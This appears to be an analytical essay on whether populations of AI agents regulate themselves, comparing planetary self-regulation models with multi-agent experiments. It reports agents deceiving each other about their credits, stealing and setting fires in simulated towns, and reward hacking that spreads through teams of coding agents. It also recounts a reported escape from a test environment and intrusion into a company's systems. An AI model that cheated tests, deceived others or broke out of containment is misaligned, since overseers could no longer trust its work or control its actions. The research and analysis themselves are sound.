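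Even where a planet regulates itself, its inhabitants may not be responsible. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lifeless Earth under a Sun that began at about 70 per cent of its present brightness. After 4.5 billion years the average surface temperature was about 14°C, the same as on the real Earth before industry. Carbon dioxide regulated the temperature, because rocks weather faster on a warmer planet and so remove more of the gas from the air. The team adjusted the clouds to produce the final temperature, so the exact match proves little, but the model does make it plausible that the Earth could have stayed habitable without life. Similarly, an economy may have stayed orderly for a long time more because of courts and police than because of the traders in it.

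### ExoGaia: counting the failures

A simulation can include the planets that no observer would ever see. *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres* (Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes one such simulation, called ExoGaia. Each planet's atmosphere can contain eight chemicals, each of which either traps heat or reflects sunlight. Some of the chemicals flow in from outside at a constant rate, and fixed geological reactions turn some chemicals into others. A planet's connectivity is the probability that a reaction links any two chemicals.

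Each microbe eats one chemical and excretes another, and mutations change its diet. All microbes grow best at the same temperature, which never evolves. Nicholson and colleagues generated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity and seeded each planet 100 times with a single species, for a total of 90,000 runs. Without life, over 70 per cent of the planets would have ended up too hot to support it.

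As with the black daisies under white clouds, regulation works only below the optimum temperature. If the temperature rises above it, the microbes eat less of the atmosphere, which mostly traps heat, and the warming usually continues until everything dies.

The table gives the number of planets out of 100 at five of the nine levels. Life took hold if it survived 1,000 time steps, and it lasted if it survived all 500,000.

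| Connectivity | Life never took hold | Life lasted in every run | Other planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 7 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 64 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 77 | 11 |

The same kinds of microbe thus succeeded every time on either 1 or 77 planets out of 100, depending on the planets' chemistry. Well-connected planets have many loops of reactions that turn microbes' waste back into food, so a few types of microbe can influence the whole atmosphere. On poorly connected planets, the microbes have to complete the loops themselves. When the temperature changes, those biological links weaken or disappear, which changes the temperature further.

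Life on some simulated planets faced an early bottleneck. It either died out soon after seeding or lasted to the end of the run. Nicholson and colleagues describe one planet where two strongly heat-trapping chemicals could build up because no geological reaction removed them. In one run, microbes evolved to eat both chemicals, and life lasted. In another run on the same planet, microbes never evolved to eat one of them, so the planet overheated and life died. A later survey of inhabited planets would include only the run in which life lasted.

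Other planets never became safe. On one, microbes held the temperature steady for about 55,000 steps while a chemical that nothing ate built up. When a microbe evolved that could eat it, the population exploded and then crashed. Life survived that crash, but a later population explosion killed everything. An observer arriving between the two explosions would have seen a planet that had recovered from a crisis.

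A mild starting climate did not help either. Of the 900 planets, 44 would have had a habitable temperature without life, but life lasted in every run on only one of them. The microbes could feed only by removing gases from the atmosphere, which tended to make conditions worse on planets that were already mild but kept the microbes alive on planets that were overheating.

Nicholson and colleagues warn that the proportions do not apply to real planets. They chose chemicals that trap heat on average, and they introduced life at its ideal temperature whenever the planet reached it. They also fixed the microbes' preferred temperature, which avoids the loss of regulation seen when daisies could adapt freely. Even with these advantages, life's prospects varied greatly with conditions the microbes had not created. For AI agents, the equivalent conditions might be the payment systems, networks and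 rules in place when they start.

### What survivors reveal

Survivors can still be useful evidence despite survivorship bias. In *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, Tyrrell (2020) simulated 100,000 planets with random feedbacks, which were as likely to amplify a change in temperature as to oppose it. He ran each planet 100 times with different starting temperatures and shocks, such as asteroid impacts. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10 and 60°C for 3 billion years.

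Only 1.45 per cent of runs succeeded. About 9 per cent of the planets succeeded at least once, and only one succeeded in all 100 of its runs. Most of the planets that ever succeeded did so fewer than ten times, according to The Conversation's *Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years*.

A planet that had succeeded once, however, had a 39 per cent chance of succeeding again, about 27 times the average for all planets. Success was therefore strong evidence that a planet had helpful feedbacks, but luck also mattered, since a successful planet was still more likely than not to fail when Tyrrell ran it again. He also built one planet with no feedbacks and another with strong stabilising ones, and ran each 1,000 times under fairly mild shocks. The planet without feedbacks failed in every run, while the other always succeeded.

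What we can learn from a surviving system also depends on what it has survived. Alcabes, Olson and Abbot (2019), in *Robustness of Gaian Feedbacks to Climate Perturbations*, added outside shocks to the ExoGaia model. The planets where life always lasted without shocks were also the ones where it was most likely to survive them, so a record of survival was some evidence of resilience. But survival also depended heavily on how fast conditions changed. On one planet, life kept the temperature fairly steady while the incoming heat slowly rose by 80 per cent, whereas a sudden change of about 30 per cent killed all life on every planet. A society that absorbed electricity over fifty years has not been tested by a change as fast as the arrival of millions of AI agents within a few years.

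Some failures also leave records. Mars has traces of ancient water, museums keep specimens of extinct birds, and company registers list firms that have closed. Astronomers may eventually count failed planets too. Lenton and colleagues suggest comparing the ages of inhabited planets, which should be older on average if life tends to stabilise its surroundings than if it has no effect. It is hard, though, to work out what ages to expect if life has no effect. Arthur and Nicholson add that if biospheres improve through collapses that preserve some diversity, the chemical signs of life should slowly grow stronger as a planet ages.

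### Which claims about AI escape the objection

Several of the arguments for self-regulating AI populations rely on examples of systems that survived. Millidge points out that societies with a fair number of criminals and sociopaths remain safe to live in, but the societies that come to mind are the ones that held together. The plankton he cites are also survivors, so we cannot infer from them how often a new mixture of competitors would stay diverse.

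Human societies may be poor evidence about AI populations, even if we count the societies that failed. People cooperate partly because nobody can achieve much alone. An advanced AI that could obtain more computing power and operate many robots might need partners less and gain more by attacking first.

Survivorship bias is less of a problem for arguments about mechanisms. Millidge's point that weaker rivals can combine to defeat a leader does not depend on any real coalition having lasted, though it can fail for other reasons, such as the rivals not cooperating. His argument from repeated trials also avoids this bias, because it depends on people seeing the failures as well as the survivors.

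Arguments from institutions vary in strength. Kiesling describes a simulated market in which a direct comparison of results with and without a price mechanism supports using one. The claim that courts or markets will keep AI agents in order because they have worked for centuries is weaker, since it leaves out the courts and markets that collapsed, and the surviving ones have dealt mainly with people.

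None of this is evidence that a population of AI agents would collapse. In the second version of the worked example, more than half of new systems survived. Researchers could find out which version is closer to the truth by starting many separate populations of agents, disturbing them, and reporting how many regulated themselves, how many lasted without regulation and how many failed. A company's record of the agent teams it still runs would not answer the question if the company had already deleted the teams that went wrong.

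## AI agents that share resources and rules

Several teams have set up small populations of AI agents, given them something to share, and counted how many lasted. These experiments directly test the first two premises, which concern whether agents depend on something they jointly alter and whether they push it back when it drifts.

### A lake shared by five agents

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that most later work builds on. Five agents, all running on the same language model, fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, and the simulation carries out all five choices at once. The agents then see who took what and talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.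 Two other versions, with a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

The rules guarantee dependence, because every agent's income comes from the lake and every catch changes it. The agents have to supply the opposing response themselves. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely. But if the stock falls to 90 tons and the agents still take 50, the remaining 40 tons double to only 80. The stock regrows to 60 tons after the next harvest and 20 after the one following, and the fourth harvest empties the lake. Under a fixed catch of 50 tons, any shortfall doubles every month, which is positive feedback. Taking half the stock each month only stops the decline, so the agents have to take less than half to refill the lake.

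The main comparison tested 13 models of the time, each in 15 runs across the three versions. Only 25 of the 195 runs succeeded, and eight models never reached the end of the twelfth month. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs.

The first harvest often decided the outcome. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the fishing version with more models and found that failures typically began with a first catch of more than 70 per cent of the fish, after which the stock lasted a month or two. With models whose agents took less than half at the start, the stock lasted all 12 months. Agents have not yet talked or seen one another's catches at the first harvest, so the difference in first catches must come from the models themselves, not from interaction.

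Allowing the agents to talk reduced overfishing by 21 per cent, and most of the talk was negotiation. Piatti and colleagues also tested a disturbance by adding a fifth agent to a group of four GPT-4o agents after three months. They instructed the newcomer to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare, and the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one of the surviving runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and reduced it after the others argued with it. The group in that run counteracted a lasting disturbance, although most runs with a newcomer failed.

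### Agents that write their own laws

GovSim's agents could only persuade one another. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let them make binding laws. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, software tests it on a copy of the lake, and the five agents vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round. It can limit catches, fine members, share out savings or expel someone. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out permanently if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings.

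Rehm used eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and ran each one five times per condition. A run counted as a success if the community completed all 12 rounds and no agent starved. Expulsion did not count as starvation.

| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
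| Capacity falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

This comes close to testing how a system responds to a disturbance with and without its feedback. The shrinking lake is a lasting disturbance, and banning laws removes part of the feedback, though the agents can still talk. Laws seemed to help in the undisturbed lake, but the difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. In the shrinking lake, laws made almost no difference to the success rate.

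GPT-5.4 Mini's agents succeeded in all five runs with a constant lake, whether or not they could make laws. They took an average of 7 units each per round, the minimum they needed, and shared the catch equally. When the lake shrank, they failed in every run, with or without laws, always after eight rounds if capacity fell to 65 and after seven if it fell to 56. A steady total catch of 35 would produce roughly this pattern, because a lake of 65 then falls to 60, 50 and 30. The community looked well regulated in a constant lake because its agents habitually took little, but they didn't cut their catch enough when the lake shrank.

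Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. Without laws, its agents overfished in every round and failed in all five runs with a constant lake, after fewer than three rounds on average. With laws, they succeeded in four of five runs. Interaction gave these agents restraint that they lacked individually. It does not always have this effect, since laws reduced Mistral Small 4's successes from three to one.

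The smallest lake yields at most 28 units a round, which is too little for five agents but exactly enough for four. Removing one agent would therefore have corrected the shortage. Agents often proposed removing members, but they voted nearly all of these proposals down. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named the members they would remove made up 17 per cent of proposals, and fewer than 2 per cent of these passed. Many would have removed more agents than necessary. In the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of the 91 passed.

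The agents' votes depended heavily on presentation. Rehm replayed a single law with small changes. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later round. In a separate test in the smallest lake, 91 per cent of agents accepted their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent after a sentence about self-interest. Because one sentence can change the response this much, it is hard to attribute the response to the population itself.

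In the smallest lake, letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, because more proposals to remove members passed. Starting the community with 100 units of savings raised it by the same amount, mostly without removing anyone. Letting one agent enact laws on its own raised it only to 15 per cent.

Other successors to GovSim vary who holds power. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds an elected leader who can guide the discussion but, as Rehm notes, can't set anyone's catch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all of GovSim's agents have the same role and the same right to fish, and gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool. Equal power is one of the conditions Millidge lists for cooperation among AIs, so GovSim's results come from a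 comparatively favourable case. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) moves the problem to a shared energy supply and calculates what a single planner could have sustained, which separates failures of coordination from shortages no group could have survived.

### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a whole town, whereas fishing is a narrow task with one obvious variable to protect. The company Emergence AI ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The copies had the same characters, rules and starting conditions, and only the language models differed.

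The agents could visit more than 40 places and use more than 120 tools, including ones for writing blogs, proposing laws and paying one another. Their energy drained constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by convincing the others, in regular votes, that it had achieved something. Agents could also steal credits, punch one another or set fire to buildings, all of which were crimes under the rules. A proposed law needed 70 per cent approval to pass.

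| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | 12 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all lost within four days) | Rose quickly until the population died | 0 |

All the Gemini agents survived even though crimes kept accumulating, while the GPT-5-mini agents had relatively little crime but died without casting a single vote. The Gemini agents' survival evidently did not depend on the crime rate. In this town, the dependence premise holds for energy and credits but looks weak for crime.

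The Gemini crime total rose in nearly a straight line for 15 days. Crimes would have slowed if the other agents had deterred offenders, and accelerated if each crime had provoked several more. Any corrections were therefore too weak to noticeably change the rate.

In the Grok town, the agents' responses to crime made things worse. On the first day, an agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, which hit back within a minute. Just over an hour later, an agent named Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Retaliation like this continued until the population died. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a town vote, so punches could not kill them directly, but theft took the credits that victims needed to recharge.

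Agents in the Claude town passed twelve measures within a day and eventually cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. They committed no crimes at any point, so their laws had no crime to reduce. Although the town looks like the best case for self-regulation, it may have been orderly because its members behaved well from the start, as those of the GPT-5.4 Mini fishing community did.

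The town had one problem that its laws could have corrected. Some agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, although the town's records showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims, more than in any other town, counting a lie told to five agents as five. The town had adopted a rule on the first day that public research claims must be testable, but its early lawmaking did not prevent the deception, which an automated check first flagged in the second week.

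### Why crime levelled off in the mixed town

The mixed town is the most interesting for this question because its crime count rose quickly and then flattened. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or the population may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that most of the agents had died. If ten agents commit 30 crimes a day and the three survivors later commit nine, the rate is still three crimes per agent per day.

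The deaths of two agents, Flora and Mira, could have flattened the curve. Both ran on Gemini, and together they committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded violations. The paper gives no dates of death, but one agent's blog post on day 12 analysed data on only five agents, so half the population may already have died. The two agents running on Claude committed three violations between them and appear to have been among the three survivors.

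A program that flagged suspicious actions of every kind produced a second count, which is noisier but covers each day. This count rose by more than 30 a day for well over a week, then by only three over the last two days. The sudden slowdown fits the loss of the main offenders better than a gradual spread of restraint. Dividing each day's crimes by the number of living agents would show which explanation is right.

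A different comparison gives better evidence of restraint. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with one another, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. That is plausible, since Grok agents that face less retaliation have less reason to retaliate themselves. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. The conflict mediator, whose instructions recommended "physical confrontations", ran on Gemini there. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns.

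Bad behavior by one agent could also provoke it in another. Kade, a Claude agent with a clean record in the all-Claude town, threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora burned down Kade's home. Flora was still setting fires two days later, so the punishment did not stop the arson.

These results come from tiny populations. Akkil and colleagues show one run per town, though they made several and report that each model's towns turned out broadly alike. They chose cheaper models, which newer ones have since replaced. The instructions encouraged some of the violence, because they listed punching and intimidation as ways to regain influence even though they also called physical violence criminal. The designers also supplied the constitution, the voting threshold and an administrator program that carried out whatever laws passed, so even the most orderly town was closer to Hayek's market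 inside a legal framework than to Daisyworld.

### What lengthens or shortens a population's life

*TerraLingua* (2026) tests one open model under different conditions rather than comparing models. It places 20 agents, all running on that model, on a grid where they look for food. They can send messages to neighbours, give or steal energy, and use energy to produce offspring. They can also leave written notes that others may read, copy or change. No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so a population lasts only if its members reproduce. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

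| Condition | Average life of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Agents cannot see existing notes | 2,251 |
| Standard | 1,671 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps, and food is plentiful | 419 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 |

A prompt that encouraged creativity was the most destructive change. The agents wrote nearly ten notes each, neglected food and offspring, and barely outlasted a single generation. They shared the same situation as agents in the standard condition, so a few words from the designer had more effect than any correction by the population.

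Plentiful food did not help either. The two conditions in which agents see more of the past differ only in food supply, and the better-fed populations died sooner on average, fought more, and defended territory more often. Five runs are too few to show that plentiful food makes populations die sooner, but they don't support the idea that agents become orderly once they have enough food.

Of all the changes tested in these studies, hiding the notes came closest to cutting a feedback channel completely. Notes let agents respond to one another across time, and groups that could read them shared more energy, divided up work and kept common records. Agents that couldn't read them were less altruistic and more aggressive, but their populations lasted about a third longer.

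Removing the notes did not shorten the population's life, as it should have if they had carried feedback that kept the population alive. The paper suggests that agents coped better without the notes because they had less to read. This may well be right, but it means the experiment changed both the feedback and the amount of reading. Replacing the notes with meaningless text of the same length would separate the two effects. For now, the result shows that a more cooperative population does not necessarily survive longer.

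### Evolution without rewards

All the agents described so far inherit their behaviour from a trained language model. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) instead describes agents with small neural networks. These networks start with random settings, and offspring inherit a slightly altered copy of their parent's. Agents that find enough resources survive and reproduce, and the largest populations exceed 60,000. Of the experiments with artificial agents, this one comes closest to having no designed goals, because it uses no rewards, training targets or instructions.

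The agents need water, energy and biomass, the material from which they make offspring. Energy regrows, but the total amount of biomass never changes. In one world, a beach slopes down to the sea. Agents sometimes wander onto dry land, fail to find their way back and die there, leaving their biomass behind. In a typical run, the biomass on land had nearly doubled after 50,000 steps. This left less in the sea, which could then support fewer agents, and the last one died at about 185,000 steps.

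The outcome changed when the agents had a compass, because some of their descendants evolved to walk inland, eat the stranded biomass and return to the water, which the team calls mining. This creates the same kind of loop as in Daisyworld. More biomass on land means more food for miners, so miners multiply and the biomass on land falls. Miners eat to reproduce, and they keep the sea fertile as a by-product. The miner itself benefits first, as does a white daisy that cools its own patch. In a typical run with a compass, miners had cleared the beach by 200,000 steps, and the population stayed largely stable until the run ended at 2 million steps. In one of the largest worlds, biomass later built up again at both ends of the beach, and mining developed there a second time.

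The table shows how many of four beach populations died out at each size.

| Width of the world (cells) | Extinct with a compass | Extinct without a compass |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 4 |
| 128 | 1 | 4 |
| 256 | 0 | 4 |
| 512 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

A further 192 runs confirmed both effects. In worlds 512 cells wide, populations died out at about 4 per cent of the rate in worlds 128 cells wide. With a compass, they died out at about 3 per cent of the rate without one. According to Bejjani and colleagues, a larger world supports more agents, which makes a chance extinction less likely and produces more mutations for selection to act on. A small population may die out before a useful mutation arrives, which is relevant to the fourth premise, survival of the transition.

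Evolving mining did not always save a population. Two populations that lived around a lake and had no compass evolved it within 75,000 steps but died out more than a million steps later.

Removing the compass is similar to cutting the feedback, because the population loses most of its ability to respond to stranded biomass. But the compass also keeps individual agents from dying on land, so removing it changes more than the feedback. A cleaner test would keep the compass and refill the beach whenever miners emptied it, so that their eating no longer reduced the stranded biomass.

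This is the strongest evidence here that artificial agents can regulate their surroundings without being told to. It is limited because these agents have no language and no training, and the designers wrote the law that conserves biomass. The loop also required that whatever damaged the habitat be food for the agents that removed it. Language model agents might cause harms such as false reviews or congested networks, but an agent that cleaned these up would usually gain nothing unless somebody paid for the work.

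### Interaction or training?

In *Emergence World*, the towns of ten identical agents differed only in the model used. Changing the model changes both how an agent behaves alone and how it responds to others, so comparing models can't show which of these affected a town's stability. Grok's towns, for example, may have collapsed because each agent was aggressive or because each agent retaliated.

Studies that keep the model fixed and change the interaction are more useful, but their results are mixed. Conversation reduced overfishing in GovSim, and laws let Claude Haiku 4.5 agents succeed in a stable lake. In *TerraLingua*, however, populations lasted longer with one channel of interaction closed, and in Rehm's shrinking lakes laws hardly changed the success rate. In the clearest cases of order, the GPT-5.4 Mini fishing community and the Claude town, no one has detected agents correcting one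 another. On present evidence, training explains most of the stability in populations of language model agents. Interaction adds some stability in mild conditions, usually through institutions that designers supplied, but seldom maintains it under sustained pressure.

This conclusion is provisional because none of these studies includes the experiment needed to test it properly. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets up part of that experiment by removing two things from GovSim: the conversation between rounds and a hint to each agent about what would happen if everyone copied its catch. The agents still see the level of the lake and everyone's earlier harvests, so they can still respond to one another through their catches.

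A full test would run the same model in the same lake under two conditions. In one, five live agents would fish together. In the other, each agent would fish alongside recordings of four agents from an earlier run. It would see as much activity, but its actions couldn't change what the others took. The researchers would then apply the same lasting push to both, such as a smaller lake or a greedy newcomer, and compare how far the stock fell. If it fell by 10 tons with live agents and by 40 with recordings, R would be 0.25, and the agents would be regulating the lake together. If it fell by 40 tons in both, any order before the push came from the habits each agent brought.

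The test would need many runs per model, with every collapse reported. It would also need populations far larger than five, because the beach populations behaved very differently at different sizes and the claim about AI concerns millions of agents.

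## Whether AI agents correct or copy misconduct

When an AI agent breaks a rule where others can see it, the others may object, ignore it or copy it. Objections that change what agents do next act as negative feedback on misconduct, while copying acts as positive feedback. Whether a population of agents restrains or multiplies misconduct depends on which feedback is stronger.

### When misconduct spreads

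Copying raises m, the average number of further bad acts that each bad act causes, and correction lowers it. If m is 0.5, then 100 bad acts lead to 50 more, those lead to 25, and the chain ends after about 200 in all. If m is 1.2, then 100 lead to 120, those lead to 144, and the number keeps growing until something else limits it.

When m is below 1, each bad act that an agent commits without any influence from others leads to a total of

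1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

bad acts, counting itself. This total is also R, the measure of regulation used for Daisyworld, because with the feedback cut it would be 1.

| Further bad acts caused by each one (m) | Total for every 100 uninfluenced acts |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 67 |
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 500 |
| Above 1 | Grows until something else limits it |

The population regulates misconduct only if m is negative, meaning that a bad act prevents more misconduct than it causes, for instance by prompting warnings that deter other agents. If m is between 0 and 1, each outbreak dies out, but the agents still commit more misconduct than they would if they couldn't see one another.

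In the simplest case, m is the number of agents that see a bad act multiplied by the chance that each copies it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) applies this to ideas that get the agents that adopt them to pass them on. If an agent with such an idea passes it to each agent it meets with probability p, the idea tends to spread once each carrier meets more than 1/p others, which is more than four when p is 0.25.

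Agents that write software often start from code that other agents have written, so a dishonest shortcut can travel with the code. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied one form of cheating, in which a program gets past an automated test without solving the problem. (Cheating here means breaking a rule. The cheats in Daisyworld broke none and only avoided a cost.) Each agent in a chain saw k earlier programs that had passed the test, wrote its own, and handed those that passed to the next agent. While cheating is still rare,

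m = kθ / u

where θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing one cheat among its k examples, and u is the chance that it passes the test when none of its examples is a cheat. With five examples and a θ of 10 per cent, m is about 0.6 for tasks that the agent passes 80 per cent of the time and 2 for tasks that it passes 25 per cent of the time. Hard tasks help cheating to spread because they leave fewer honest programs to dilute it.

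Hu and colleagues estimated m at 3.4 (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the cheating programs contained comments justifying the cheat. Without such comments, m was below 1. Along the chains, the justifications became more common and more persuasive, and cheating increased. The team then mixed in correct programs and calculated that cheating should stop growing once these made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. Cheating grew when no correct programs were added, persisted when they made up 36 per cent of the candidates, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. The condition predicted the outcome well in this case, but the researchers supplied the correct programs.

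### Correction on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network meant only for AI agents. In *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked at whether these agents correct each other without anyone organising it. Their archive contains 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents. They scored each post by counting phrases that tell readers to do something, and used fixed rules to classify each comment as affirming, corrective, adverse or neutral.

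Comments were more likely to be corrective on more directive posts. The odds of a correction rose by a factor of 1.136 (95 per cent interval 1.043 to 1.237) for each standard deviation increase in a post's directiveness score. This effect is small, so if 10 per cent of comments on an average post were corrective, about 11.2 per cent would be corrective on a post one standard deviation more directive. The score measures wording, not misconduct, so harmless advice on backing up files could score higher than a calmly worded lie.

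For this to count as regulation, corrections would also have to reduce the behaviour being corrected. Manik and Wang compared comments in the 12 hours before and after each thread's first correction. Across all usable threads, the median change was close to zero. In the 32 threads where earlier comments had included directive language, the mean score fell by 0.182, with an interval from a fall of 0.358 to a rise of 0.013, so the data are compatible with no change. The median fell by 0.225, and its interval excludes zero.

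Even the fall in the median may be regression to the mean, caused by how Manik and Wang chose the threads. Suppose that every comment has a 20 per cent chance of being directive, regardless of the other comments, and that each thread has two comments before the correction and two after. If we keep only the threads with at least one directive comment before the correction, about 56 per cent of the earlier comments will be directive, because we have removed every thread that started at zero. Of the later comments, 20 per cent will be directive, so the rate appears to fall by almost two thirds even though the corrections did nothing.

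The remedy is to compare corrected threads with similar uncorrected ones. Manik and Wang made a rough comparison like this and found small differences that depended on how they defined an early correction. They also followed individual agents for 5, 10 or 20 contributions after a correction. The agents became slightly less directive, but the change was not distinguishable from zero. This agrees with *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), which found that Moltbook's agents ignored community feedback and did not adapt to those they interacted with.

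### How far people steered the agents

Some of Moltbook's corrections may also have come from people. Many of its agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests a person was prompting them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used posting regularity to classify 9,838 agents with at least five posts each. About 15 per cent looked autonomous, 55 per cent human-influenced and 30 per cent unclear. When a 44-hour shutdown forced owners to log their agents in again, the agents with irregular timing came back first, which supports the method. Li also reports that security researchers traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to roughly 17,000 human accounts.

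Li's sample differs from Manik and Wang's, so we can't tell from these percentages how many of the corrections came from people. Nor can we tell from timing, because an agent that posts every four hours may be following detailed instructions. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that specify what Moltbook's agents believe and how they post. Interviews in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) suggest that owners mostly shape the material and constraints, and leave individual posts to the agent. If an owner had told an agent to warn others about risky instructions, its corrections would be partly designed.

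The clearest change in conduct on Moltbook came from its operators. Four accounts had produced about 32 per cent of all comments, and their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the operators intervened.

### Copying in teams of coding agents

The evidence for copying is much stronger, because it comes from controlled experiments that measured what agents did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

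Most of the experiments used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table combines results from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

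The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats went on to cheat. At that rate, three readers per cheat would bring m to about 1, though some of those agents would have cheated anyway.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, and they can still see the method after the cheat is rejected. Hu and colleagues calculate that review can stop the spread if the next agent sees only accepted programs. If m would otherwise be 3.4, the reviewer must accept cheats less than 29 per cent as often as it accepts other passing programs. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would reduce the copying.

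Some agents cheated without copying others. In the first round of one experiment, before the teams had any shared work to read, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced most of this to a sentence in which the designer told agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. The cheating then spread as the agents interacted.

Agents also carried the habit of cheating to new problems. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared, at 39 and 32 per cent.

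Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted ones were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, multiplying by about 1.4 each round.

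This growth rate is only a rough guide to m. About 21 of the 191 live agents in each network cheated early on, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so it can't have directly caused most of that cheating. Another of Vaid's experiments suggests a cause, since 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Cheating also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat in the networks that worked on a different one.

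Agents outside such experiments have also picked up misconduct from one another. According to OpenAI, agents on separate tasks began sharing information through an improvised message board. Its models then escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive to what they read there.

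### When a warning changes conduct

Vaid's experiments also show that warnings can reduce cheating. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them.

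A warning was much less effective when it came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 20 per cent after the same warning when the cheat had no label.

However, Vaid decided when honest agents would post these warnings, and the planted agents stayed honest whatever they saw. This is a problem for the durability premise because, in an ordinary population, the agents that might give warnings can also start to cheat after seeing cheating accepted, which would remove the correction just when the population needed it.

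For a population of agents to regulate itself, the agents must produce corrections on their own, and those corrections must change conduct. Moltbook's agents produced corrections without anyone organising an experiment, but nobody has shown that these changed conduct. The warnings in Vaid's study did change conduct, but the researcher supplied them. Vaid cites a case study by Paglieri and colleagues that met only the first requirement, because agents reported a cheat to their group but lacked the tools to stop it spreading.

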